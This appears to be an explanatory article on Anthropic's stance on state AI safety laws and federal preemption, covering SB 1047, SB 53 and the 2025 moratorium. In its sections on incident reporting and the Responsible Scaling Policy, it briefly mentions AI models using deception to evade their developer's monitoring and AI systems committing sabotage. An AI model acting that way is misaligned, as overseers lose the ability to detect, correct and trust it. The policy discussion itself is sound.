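# Anthropic's positions on state AI bills and federal preemption

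## State AI laws, federal preemption and Anthropic's place in the debate

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 because they were concerned about the risks of advanced AI, which the company now develops and sells. It is one of the few frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, and AI safety laws would mainly bind these firms. Each law uses computing power, cost or revenue to define which developers it covers. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and take in at least $500 million a year. Anthropic says on its *Policy* page that industry alone should not govern a technology moving this fast.

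Since 2024 Anthropic has taken that view to state legislatures and to Congress. The debate there is partly about what the rules should require and partly about which government should write them. The second question depends on whether federal law preempts, or overrides, state law.

### How preemption works

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Preemption* (2023), distinguishes two forms of preemption. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, a court concludes from a federal statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law, even without an express clause on the point.

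Courts draw that conclusion in two situations. One is field preemption, where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add rules, as with nuclear safety. The other is conflict preemption, where a company cannot obey both laws or where the state law obstructs a federal goal. The Supreme Court interprets impossibility broadly and has found it even when a company could have satisfied both laws by taking its product off the market.

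An express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption. In a car safety case, the Supreme Court held that federal rules blocked injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not cover. Congress can guard against this with a savings clause, which protects chosen categories of state law. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' traditional powers, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

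This is why lobbyists and legislators fight over single phrases. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that any federal AI law should not "occupy the field of AI regulation", should not displace state law "by implication", and should leave state statutory and common-law claims alone. Each phrase closes off one way a court might extend a federal law beyond its text.

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives examples of ceilings with very different results. When Congress overrode state food-labelling laws, it wrote tough national rules and let the states enforce them, though not change them. But less than a month after Vermont's requirement to label genetically modified food took effect, Congress replaced it with a far weaker rule. Opponents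 of federal AI bills fear an outcome like Vermont's. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that a House draft of June 2026 "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Congress can also compromise between full preemption and none. In 1967 it overrode state rules on car emissions but let California seek a waiver, so manufacturers had to meet two standards instead of fifty. Preemption can also be temporary. The same House draft would have displaced state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

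A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, with or without federal rules in their place. The version that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, without creating federal rules to replace them. It would therefore have removed duties, whereas preemption by a federal standard replaces them with others. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has not typically preempted state law without a replacement. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved.

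In practice, a federal standard could amount to a moratorium for its first few years. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a preemption clause can take effect quickly, while the testing methods and certified assessors that a federal regime needs would take years to build. If Congress enacted preemption first, state law would be gone before the federal substitute worked.

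### Why the states moved first

States acted on AI because Congress had not. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, a state legislator who acts during a deadlock in Washington may force Congress to respond, show that an approach is workable, or at least give the state something to bargain with when federal rules arrive. California took this route in the early 1960s, when it issued the country's first limits on car exhaust in response to smog over Los Angeles. Manufacturers fought the limits, then argued that California was a special case, and asked for a national standard only when New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules.

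California has a further advantage with AI because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's first frontier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) survey of these bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding versions had failed and that the ones close to existing industry practice had become law.

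The usual argument for a single national rule is that a company cannot sensibly follow fifty different ones. In November 2025 President Donald Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a tally of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024, but most of these were narrow and concerned uses of AI, such as fake sexual images or political advertising. Only Colorado had placed extensive duties on developers, and its law dealt with discrimination in decisions like hiring and lending. Conflicting state rules on training frontier models were plausible at that point, but still largely hypothetical.

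Still, the argument for national rules is strongest for the training of frontier models. The product is much the same in every state, most of the costs come up front, and the federal government has expertise on biological weapons and cyberattacks that a state agency would struggle to hire. A state that sets a bad rule also harms people in other states, who have no vote there.

Defenders of state action answer that states can experiment, that voters have more influence over a state legislature than over Congress, and that state courts can compensate people whom a federal regulator has failed to protect. A single regulator also doesn't guarantee light regulation, and it could slow down the companies that ask for one. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, both national bodies that critics blame for slowing innovation.

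Anthropic has taken a position between the camps. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) wrote that Washington was the best place to address frontier safety but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus" there. Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) that by 10 June 2026 the company had asked Congress to leave state rules standing unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks, the risks of mass casualties or very large damage from an AI model.

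### The regulatory tools, from lightest to strictest

How rigorous a law is depends on which tools it contains. The lightest is a duty to publish a safety framework, the developer's written plan for testing its models and limiting catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the precautions, so it can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. It violates the law if it publishes no plan or doesn't follow the one it published.

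Incident reporting adds a duty to tell the government when something has gone wrong. In California and Illinois, the deadline is usually 15 days, or 24 hours if people face an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to CSIS. Anthropic's proposed definition of a reportable incident includes theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring. A law that requires publication and incident reporting but does not dictate precautions is a transparency law.

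Liability after harm lets courts make a developer pay for damage it has caused. State common law already allows some such claims, so legislators argue over whether to extend that exposure or shield developers from it. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without prescribing how. It works less well for catastrophes, which the state laws define by thresholds such as 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, because a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. Some lawmakers have therefore wanted pre-harm enforcement, which is legal action against a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurs.

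In an outside audit, an independent evaluator tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices and reports on them, so the developer is no longer the only judge of its own work. Legislators in California and New York wrote mandatory audits into versions of their bills and then removed them, while Illinois kept them. A developer free to choose its auditor may pick a lenient one. In its framework, Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best of them to developers at random.

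Licensing requires permission in advance, so that without the government's approval the developer may not proceed. Nuclear power is the standard comparison: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants and keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial one. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require them. (Anthropic's framework does discuss licences, but for evaluators and not for developers.)

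The strongest measure is blocking power, a government's legal authority to stop the release or use of a dangerous model. Its effect depends largely on who decides and on what evidence. Anthropic's framework gives legislators several options. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Legislators could limit the agency to a fixed list of violations, or require it to win a lawsuit first.

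The ranking is only approximate, because a blocking power that an agency can use only through the courts may burden a developer less than a licence for every new model. The choice of tool also affects the bargaining over preemption, because members of Congress can offer stricter federal rules in exchange for removing state ones. A Senate draft of September 2026 made that trade by pairing a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

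### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

At its core, such a plan commits the developer to certain precautions if a model gains certain dangerous abilities. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic commits to maintaining its existing protections, including automated filters on what the model will discuss, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the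 filters, and security against theft. A higher threshold covers models that could substitute for one of the few hundred specialists in the world able to devise new weapons.

The other two thresholds concern the AI systems themselves. One covers systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Such systems will probably appear first inside AI companies. The other covers automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

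Alongside its own plans, Anthropic lists what it thinks every frontier developer should do, which is generally to make a strong argument that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but version 3.0 (February 2026) ended that commitment. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the world may be less safe.

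The policy also provides for Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models. The company aims to submit these reports to outside reviewers. The policy also includes a roadmap of safety goals that are explicitly not "hard commitments". All of this is voluntary, and version 3.4 is the policy's ninth version in under three years.

A transparency law like SB 53 makes a developer's published safety framework enforceable without fixing its content. Developers that fail to keep to their frameworks face financial penalties. Anthropic set out its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company addresses the law's requirements in documents separate from its voluntary policy. That policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the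 gravest harms, such as threats to human existence, and sets no numerical threshold.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Such an overlap invites accusations of regulatory capture.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the firms it regulates rather than the public, often by burdening their rivals. Strict rules can do this as well as lax ones, since a cost that a large company absorbs easily may keep a small one out of the market.

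| Date | Bill or event | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Support if amended; cautiously favourable after amendments |
| June 2025 | Proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Opposed |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Endorsed |
| October 2025 | White House adviser David Sacks alleges regulatory capture | Rejected the charge |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act becomes law | Supported |
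| Spring 2026 | Illinois's SB 3444, on developers' liability | Opposed |
| May 2026 | Illinois legislature passes SB 315, on transparency and outside audits | Supported |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | Preemption only with a rigorous federal law |
| October 2026 | Leak of a draft federal bill | Its own proposal |

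## California's SB 1047 and the "support if amended" letter, 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 to make frontier developers guard against catastrophes and to let the state act against those that didn't. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The California Senate passed it on 21 May 2024, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), and only one senator voted against it. The main fight over the bill took place that summer in the Assembly, the legislature's other chamber, and Anthropic joined it.

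### The bill before the amendments

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million in computing power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which analysed the bill in June, described these as models "not yet known to exist". The bill aimed to prevent what it called critical harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
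- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that autonomously did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol, and build the ability to shut the model down. The framework had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and name specific tests sufficient to provide that assurance. Unlike under a transparency law, a developer could therefore break the law by writing a poor plan, even if it followed the plan exactly. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards, and it could not release the model if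 an unreasonable risk remained.

A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' yearly certifications, accredit independent evaluators and advise the attorney general on possible violations. From 2028, developers would need a certificate from one of those evaluators before release.

The attorney general could sue a developer for up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for later violations. Courts could also award damages or order a shutdown. According to the committee, those two remedies were available only after harm or when a threat was imminent, but the penalties carried no such condition. The committee wrote that the requirements were "not onerous" and that the bill did not create a licensing regime.

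### The letter of 23 July

Anthropic (2024) set out its position in a seven-page letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and Axios (2024) reported on it two days later. The letter was headed "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", but Anthropic said it did not support the bill "in its current form".

Anthropic accepted the bill's premise. It told Wicks that future AI systems could cause catastrophes, through misuse or by acting on their own, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the danger. It agreed that frontier developers should have safety frameworks, be honest with the public about them, and be pushed to make them work. It called these elements the bill's "safety core" and proposed removing most of the rest.

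Anthropic mainly objected to letting the state enforce standards before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state would probably enforce some wrong ones. As evidence, it cited its experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a first framework that was less than a year old. Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, but the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

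Anthropic also objected to the Frontier Model Division and to new enforcement powers for the attorney general and the labor commissioner. It said the Division would have a broad, vague mandate in a fast-moving technical field and no experience building frontier models. It warned that the Division might harm start-ups and independent developers too, depending on its opinions or politics.

Anthropic's remaining complaint concerned provisions that it thought did little about catastrophic risk. One would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices. Another would have made cloud companies collect identifying information from customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Anthropic said that the customer checks duplicated federal requirements. (Amazon, a large cloud provider, was also one of Anthropic's investors.)

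Anthropic proposed replacing pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents. Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow a framework, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a defect in the framework contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

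Anthropic then listed more than a dozen changes and said it was "committed to supporting the bill if all of our proposed amendments are made". If the committee accepted only some of them, the company "may or may not" support the bill.

### The argument over deterrence

Anthropic concluded that AI developers owe the public a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse of their models and take reasonable steps against it, and that the bill should write that duty into the law of negligence. It compared developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, no court would blame the manufacturer, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse. Developers also know more about their models than any agency does, so a developer that expects to pay for a disaster has both the motive and the knowledge to prevent it.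 Anthropic thought this should satisfy even people who doubt catastrophic risk, since they could decline to take precautions and accept liability if a catastrophe occurred.

Anthropic's proposal would have given up a power that safety advocates valued, the attorney general's ability to sue over an inadequate plan. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong that goes through the letter request by request, identifies this power as the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe. The power matters because some harms are hard to remedy afterwards. The writer conceded that it could also impose unjustified economic costs, and was unsure whether the bill as a whole would do good.

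A commenter on the post used numbers to illustrate how liability can fall short when a disaster costs more than the company is worth. A developer worth $5 billion that causes $1 billion of damage can pay, so liability gives it the right incentive. If it causes $400 billion of damage, it can lose at most $5 billion, about one eightieth of the harm. The commenter proposed penalising the risk itself, as governments do when they fine nuclear plants for unsafe practices that have hurt nobody. Another commenter preferred compulsory insurance, which would work if insurers could price the risk accurately and if catastrophes small enough for an insurer to survive came first.

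Anthropic's point about ignorance was fair in 2024, when only a handful of companies had written safety frameworks. But deterrence still requires someone to judge them. Under Anthropic's proposal, a court would have to decide whether a framework fell short of "best practices or relevant standards", and the LessWrong writer noted that courts would have no specialists in the subject. The court would have the benefit of hindsight, and by then more companies would probably have tried more methods, but it would be ruling after the catastrophe had happened.

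### What the August amendments changed

On 15 August the Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The most important one limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. A developer would have to take the care that a reasonable person would take in its position, rather than write a plan that provided assurance about the model.

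The table compares Anthropic's requests with *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as the California Legislature passed it at the end of the month.

| Anthropic's request in July | Granted in August? |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored frameworks, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly. Penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek court orders over any violation |
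| Count the quality of a framework when judging "reasonable care" | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but its main duties moved to the Government Operations Agency, under a board enlarged from five members to nine |
| Let that agency raise the thresholds for covered models | Partly. The agency would update the computing threshold every year, while the $100 million threshold stayed in the statute |
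| Drop uniform pricing | Yes |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | No |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the framework | No. Employees could also report any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Remove contractors and subcontractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly. They stayed covered but could use the developer's internal reporting process |
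| Report incidents within 15 days instead of 72 hours | No |
| Ask for less precise and reproducible testing plans | Partly. Developers would record their tests before release instead of before training, still in enough detail for others to repeat them |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before its formal assessment | Yes. The duty to assess a model did not apply to use for reasonable evaluation |
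| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Yes |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete the catch-all clause | No |
| Publish a redacted framework instead of filing it with the Division | Yes, with a copy to the attorney general |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly. The bill adopted the $10 million figure |
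| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | Partly. The bill stopped naming deletion as a remedy but did not add the alternative |

Anthropic got most of what it wanted on enforcement and institutions, and the least on reporting. It had argued that a 72-hour deadline would distract staff dealing with an incident. Wiener kept the deadline in SB 1047, but its successor, SB 53, usually allows 15 days.

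The whistleblower request is harder to defend. Anthropic feared that employees might leak trade secrets over matters that had little to do with catastrophe, and said its changes would not limit existing protections in California's Labor Code. But the bill protected disclosures to the attorney general and the labor commissioner, not to the press or competitors. The LessWrong writer found it odd that a company should be free to stop an employee from telling the attorney general about a dangerous model when the employee had reasonable cause for alarm.

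The same writer was willing to side with Anthropic on the customer checks if the federal requirements actually overlapped with them and did not rest on an executive order that the next president could repeal.

### A $600 million cyberattack under three versions of the bill

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. It publishes a safety framework with only superficial tests for hacking ability, and follows it faithfully. A year later, criminals use precise instructions from the model to disable part of California's power grid, causing $600 million of damage.

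Under the bill as it stood in July, the state could have acted before the attack. The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the developer's certification and could have advised the attorney general that the framework did not provide reasonable assurance. The attorney general could then have sued for a penalty of up to about $20 million, assuming computing was the only cost apart from labour. This depended on the Division, which did not yet exist, noticing the weakness. After the attack, the attorney general could have sought penalties, damages for the victims and an order to shut down or delete the model.

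Under Anthropic's version, the state could have done almost nothing before the attack. Because the developer had published a framework, followed it and not lied about it, the attorney general could have intervened only by showing that a catastrophe was imminent. After the attack, a court would have counted the poor framework against the developer when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, and the developer could have been liable alongside the criminals. Anthropic did not ask for lower penalties in cases where harm had occurred.

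The amended bill fell between the two. Before the attack, the attorney general could have fined the developer only if there was an imminent threat, but could have asked a court to order the developer to fix its framework, because the duty of reasonable care still applied to the framework's contents. Calvin said the bar for such an order was high, because California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent evaluator for a yearly audit and publish a redacted copy of the report. This might have made the weakness public, but the developer would not have had to adopt the evaluator's recommendations. After the attack, the attorney general could have sought up to $20 million in penalties for a first violation, plus damages, including punitive damages. The court would have considered the framework's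 quality, how faithfully the developer followed it and how it compared with similar developers' frameworks.

So the three versions differ far more before the attack than after it. If the damage were $600 million, deterrence could plausibly work, since a large developer could pay the full amount and would want to avoid doing so. The penalty would be a thirtieth of the damage, so it would matter much less than the victims' claims.

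The target also matters, because the cyberattack clause applied only to critical infrastructure. If the criminals had attacked a chain of clothing shops instead of the power grid, the clause would not have covered the damage, however large.

Anthropic wanted the state to be able to enforce the duty to publish a framework even if no harm had occurred. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could have obtained a court order against a developer that published none, but a civil penalty only if the failure caused harm or an imminent threat. On this point, the amendments limited enforcement more than Anthropic had asked.

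### The letter to Governor Newsom

Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August, before the full Assembly had voted. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

Amodei saw three benefits in the bill. It would require every frontier developer to adopt a safety framework and be honest about it. Some developers still had no framework, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. The bill would also make clear that developers could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and it would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk. Compliance looked feasible for companies like Anthropic, and the thresholds largely exempted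 smaller ones.

Amodei's concerns were mostly about the pre-harm enforcement that remained in the bill. The Government Operations Agency would issue non-binding guidance on frameworks and binding rules for evaluators, who would check developers against the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care. Amodei didn't expect this to restore the old Division's power indirectly, but he thought the wording was ambiguous enough to worry about. He called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before harm "a vector for overreach". He also repeated the complaints about customer checks, reporting deadlines and whistleblowers. He wrote that these burdens would probably be manageable if the state implemented the law judiciously.

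Amodei offered the letter as help with Newsom's decision and did not ask him to sign the bill. He ended by urging California to adopt "some framework" with transparent safety practices, incentives to make them effective, and as little collateral damage as possible. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic wanted such a framework "whether or not that framework is SB-1047".

Anthropic's letter went further than its July pledge to support the bill if amended. Wiener had not accepted all the changes the company requested, so it was free to stay silent or oppose the bill. But Anthropic was unsure of its conclusion, so the letter would not have given much political cover to a governor who wanted to sign.

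Amodei clearly favored state action. He wrote that Congress might in theory be best placed to deal with national security risks, but he doubted that it would act in time. Anthropic gave much the same reason for endorsing SB 53 a year later. His letter also conceded to critics of deterrence that publication alone might let companies declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. He therefore thought tougher incentives were necessary and suggested stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules, followed by prescriptive rules as the industry matured.

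### How others received the letters

Wiener was willing to negotiate with Anthropic. He told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom while the state had a large budget deficit. He added, "I would not agree to amendments that would make it weak." KQED described Anthropic as the first major generative AI developer to signal publicly that it would work with him.

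Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill to the end, while Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position and preferred federal legislation.

Business groups were also unwilling to bargain. Eight days after the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, and asked for a national approach instead.

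Some critics objected to the bill's liability provisions, which Anthropic wanted to strengthen. According to *SB 1047 is Amended*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, these provisions would make it difficult or impossible to release the most advanced models openly, for anyone to download and modify. A developer cannot control what strangers do with such a model, but might be held liable for it. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and AI investor, made a similar argument about the threat of lawsuits to KQED. He welcomed attempts to improve the text only because "a bad bill is better than a very bad bill". Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps on its own systems, so liability for misuse was less of a threat to its business.

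Members of Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area also continued to oppose the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" in an open letter published after the amendments, and Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna opposed it too. Pelosi still objected after the Assembly vote, as KQED reported in *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. They objected to the bill itself, and Anthropic's qualified approval did not visibly change their minds.

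Safety advocates were divided. Some objected that Anthropic warned of catastrophe but wanted the state to wait for one before acting. The LessWrong writer thought the July requests were out of keeping with a major concern about human extinction, because early lawsuits, reproducible tests and broad whistleblower protection make most sense when a disaster cannot be undone. Others were content with the outcome. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog judged that the amendments left the framework for holding developers liable intact. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten post based on accounts from anonymous supporters of the bill, said that Anthropic "dithered" and then came out in support once Wiener had taken its feedback into account. This described Anthropic's position as a little warmer than Amodei's own writing did.

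### The veto, and whether the amendments helped

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone deployed it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

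Newsom's objections had almost nothing in common with Anthropic's. Amodei had considered it a strength that the thresholds spared smaller companies, but Newsom treated the bill's focus on larger ones as its central flaw. He also did not share Anthropic's objection to enforcement before harm occurred. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and accepted that a California-only law might be justified while Congress did nothing.

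Supporters of the bill doubted that the governor had given his real reasons for the veto. The Astral Codex Ten account noted that neither side had asked for rules on small models and suggested, without offering proof, that technology investors close to the governor had influenced him. Senator Wiener's office said in a statement that the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

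The bill's text strongly supports the claim that Anthropic weakened it. The company asked for the removal of the Division and most pre-harm penalties, and the amended bill dropped both. Others had wanted these changes too, so Anthropic isn't solely responsible for them, but it was the only leading developer to offer its support in return. The attorney general could still seek injunctions, though not fines for a bad plan, so KQED exaggerated when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe.

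The case that Anthropic made the bill passable is weaker. The company had predicted that a narrower bill would win broader support. The Senate had passed the stricter version by 32 votes to 1, and it passed the amended one with fewer votes in favour and eight more against. The main corporate opponents still opposed the bill, and the governor, whose signature Wiener had hoped to win, vetoed it. The only clear gain was Anthropic's own cautious approval. The original bill might have died in the Appropriations Committee or lost more votes as the lobbying grew, however, and Wiener evidently thought the changes were worth making.

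The bargain influenced SB 1047's successor, SB 53, a transparency law close to the rules Anthropic had proposed in July 2024 for the period before any harm occurred. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047.

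## The attempts to ban state AI laws, 2025 to early 2026

In May 2025, while Wiener's successor to SB 1047 was still moving through the California legislature, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. They put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. The House passed the package 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

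The year before, Amodei had doubted that Congress would act in time. Congress was now proposing to ban state AI laws without replacing them.

### What the House version would have barred

The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to the text reprinted by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that opposed it. The bill defined an automated decision system as any process that used machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics to produce a simplified output, such as a score, that influenced or replaced a human decision. This definition was broad enough to include ordinary statistical software. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, warned in *Impacts of Section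 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the same definition in the Senate's version could block state oversight of insurance algorithms, self-driving vehicles and utility rates.

States could still have enforced any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. They could also have enforced laws whose primary purpose and effect were to make AI easier to deploy, as long as these imposed no special duties on AI, among other conditions. A general law against fraud would not have met the purpose requirement, even though it treats AI like any other software. Courts would have had to decide whether such a law "regulated" AI at all.

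The bill barred states from imposing documentation requirements on AI, so a transparency law for frontier developers would clearly have become unenforceable unless it carried criminal penalties. The bill also barred civil liability requirements, and this would have ruled out the duty that Anthropic had asked California to write into negligence law in 2024.

### The case for the moratorium

Supporters' best argument was that differing state laws burden small companies. A start-up that sells an AI product online may have customers in every state within weeks, and must then check each state's definitions and duties before it has much revenue. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, said that doing this "on a paper-thin budget" had become a complete barrier to entry. Its statement was one of eleven that the Senate Commerce Committee collected in *Conservatives, Little Tech,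 and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Large companies can afford the lawyers, so differing state laws may protect them from competition.

Supporters also wanted to give Congress time to decide for the whole country, instead of leaving the strictest state to set the rules in practice. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the moratorium a compromise that put "getting regulation right over getting it fast".

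The third argument concerned China. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said that the winner of the AI race would build its values into the technology, and that China would use it for surveillance and control. In the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he also cited the light regulation of the early internet under President Bill Clinton as the model.

There was little evidence that state laws conflicted. For *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the newsletter Obsolete asked supporters of the ban to name two state laws that a company could not obey at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI, but gave no example of a direct contradiction. Following 57 definitions still costs money, even if they never contradict each other. The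 argument about competition with China was weaker, since China already regulated AI far more strictly than the United States and, as Obsolete noted, was catching up anyway.

### Where other AI companies and investors stood

Most of the industry wanted preemption, though not every company had asked for a ban with no federal rules. Obsolete compared the suggestions that companies had sent the Trump administration earlier in 2025 for its AI Action Plan. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for several of the largest companies were pressing the Senate for the moratorium, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) described the public campaign.

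| Company | Request for the AI Action Plan | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a "purely voluntary" federal framework | Its chief lobbyist backed preemption |
| Google | Preemption, with a national framework for frontier models | Lobbyists sought the moratorium |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws at odds with the administration's agenda | Lobbyists sought the moratorium; a group it funds bought advertising |
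| Amazon | Complained of a patchwork without asking for preemption | Lobbyists sought the moratorium |
| Microsoft | Did not mention preemption | Lobbyists sought the moratorium |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Preemption of state limits on model development | Its co-founder Marc Andreessen promoted the moratorium online |
| Anthropic | Did not mention preemption | Opposed the moratorium |

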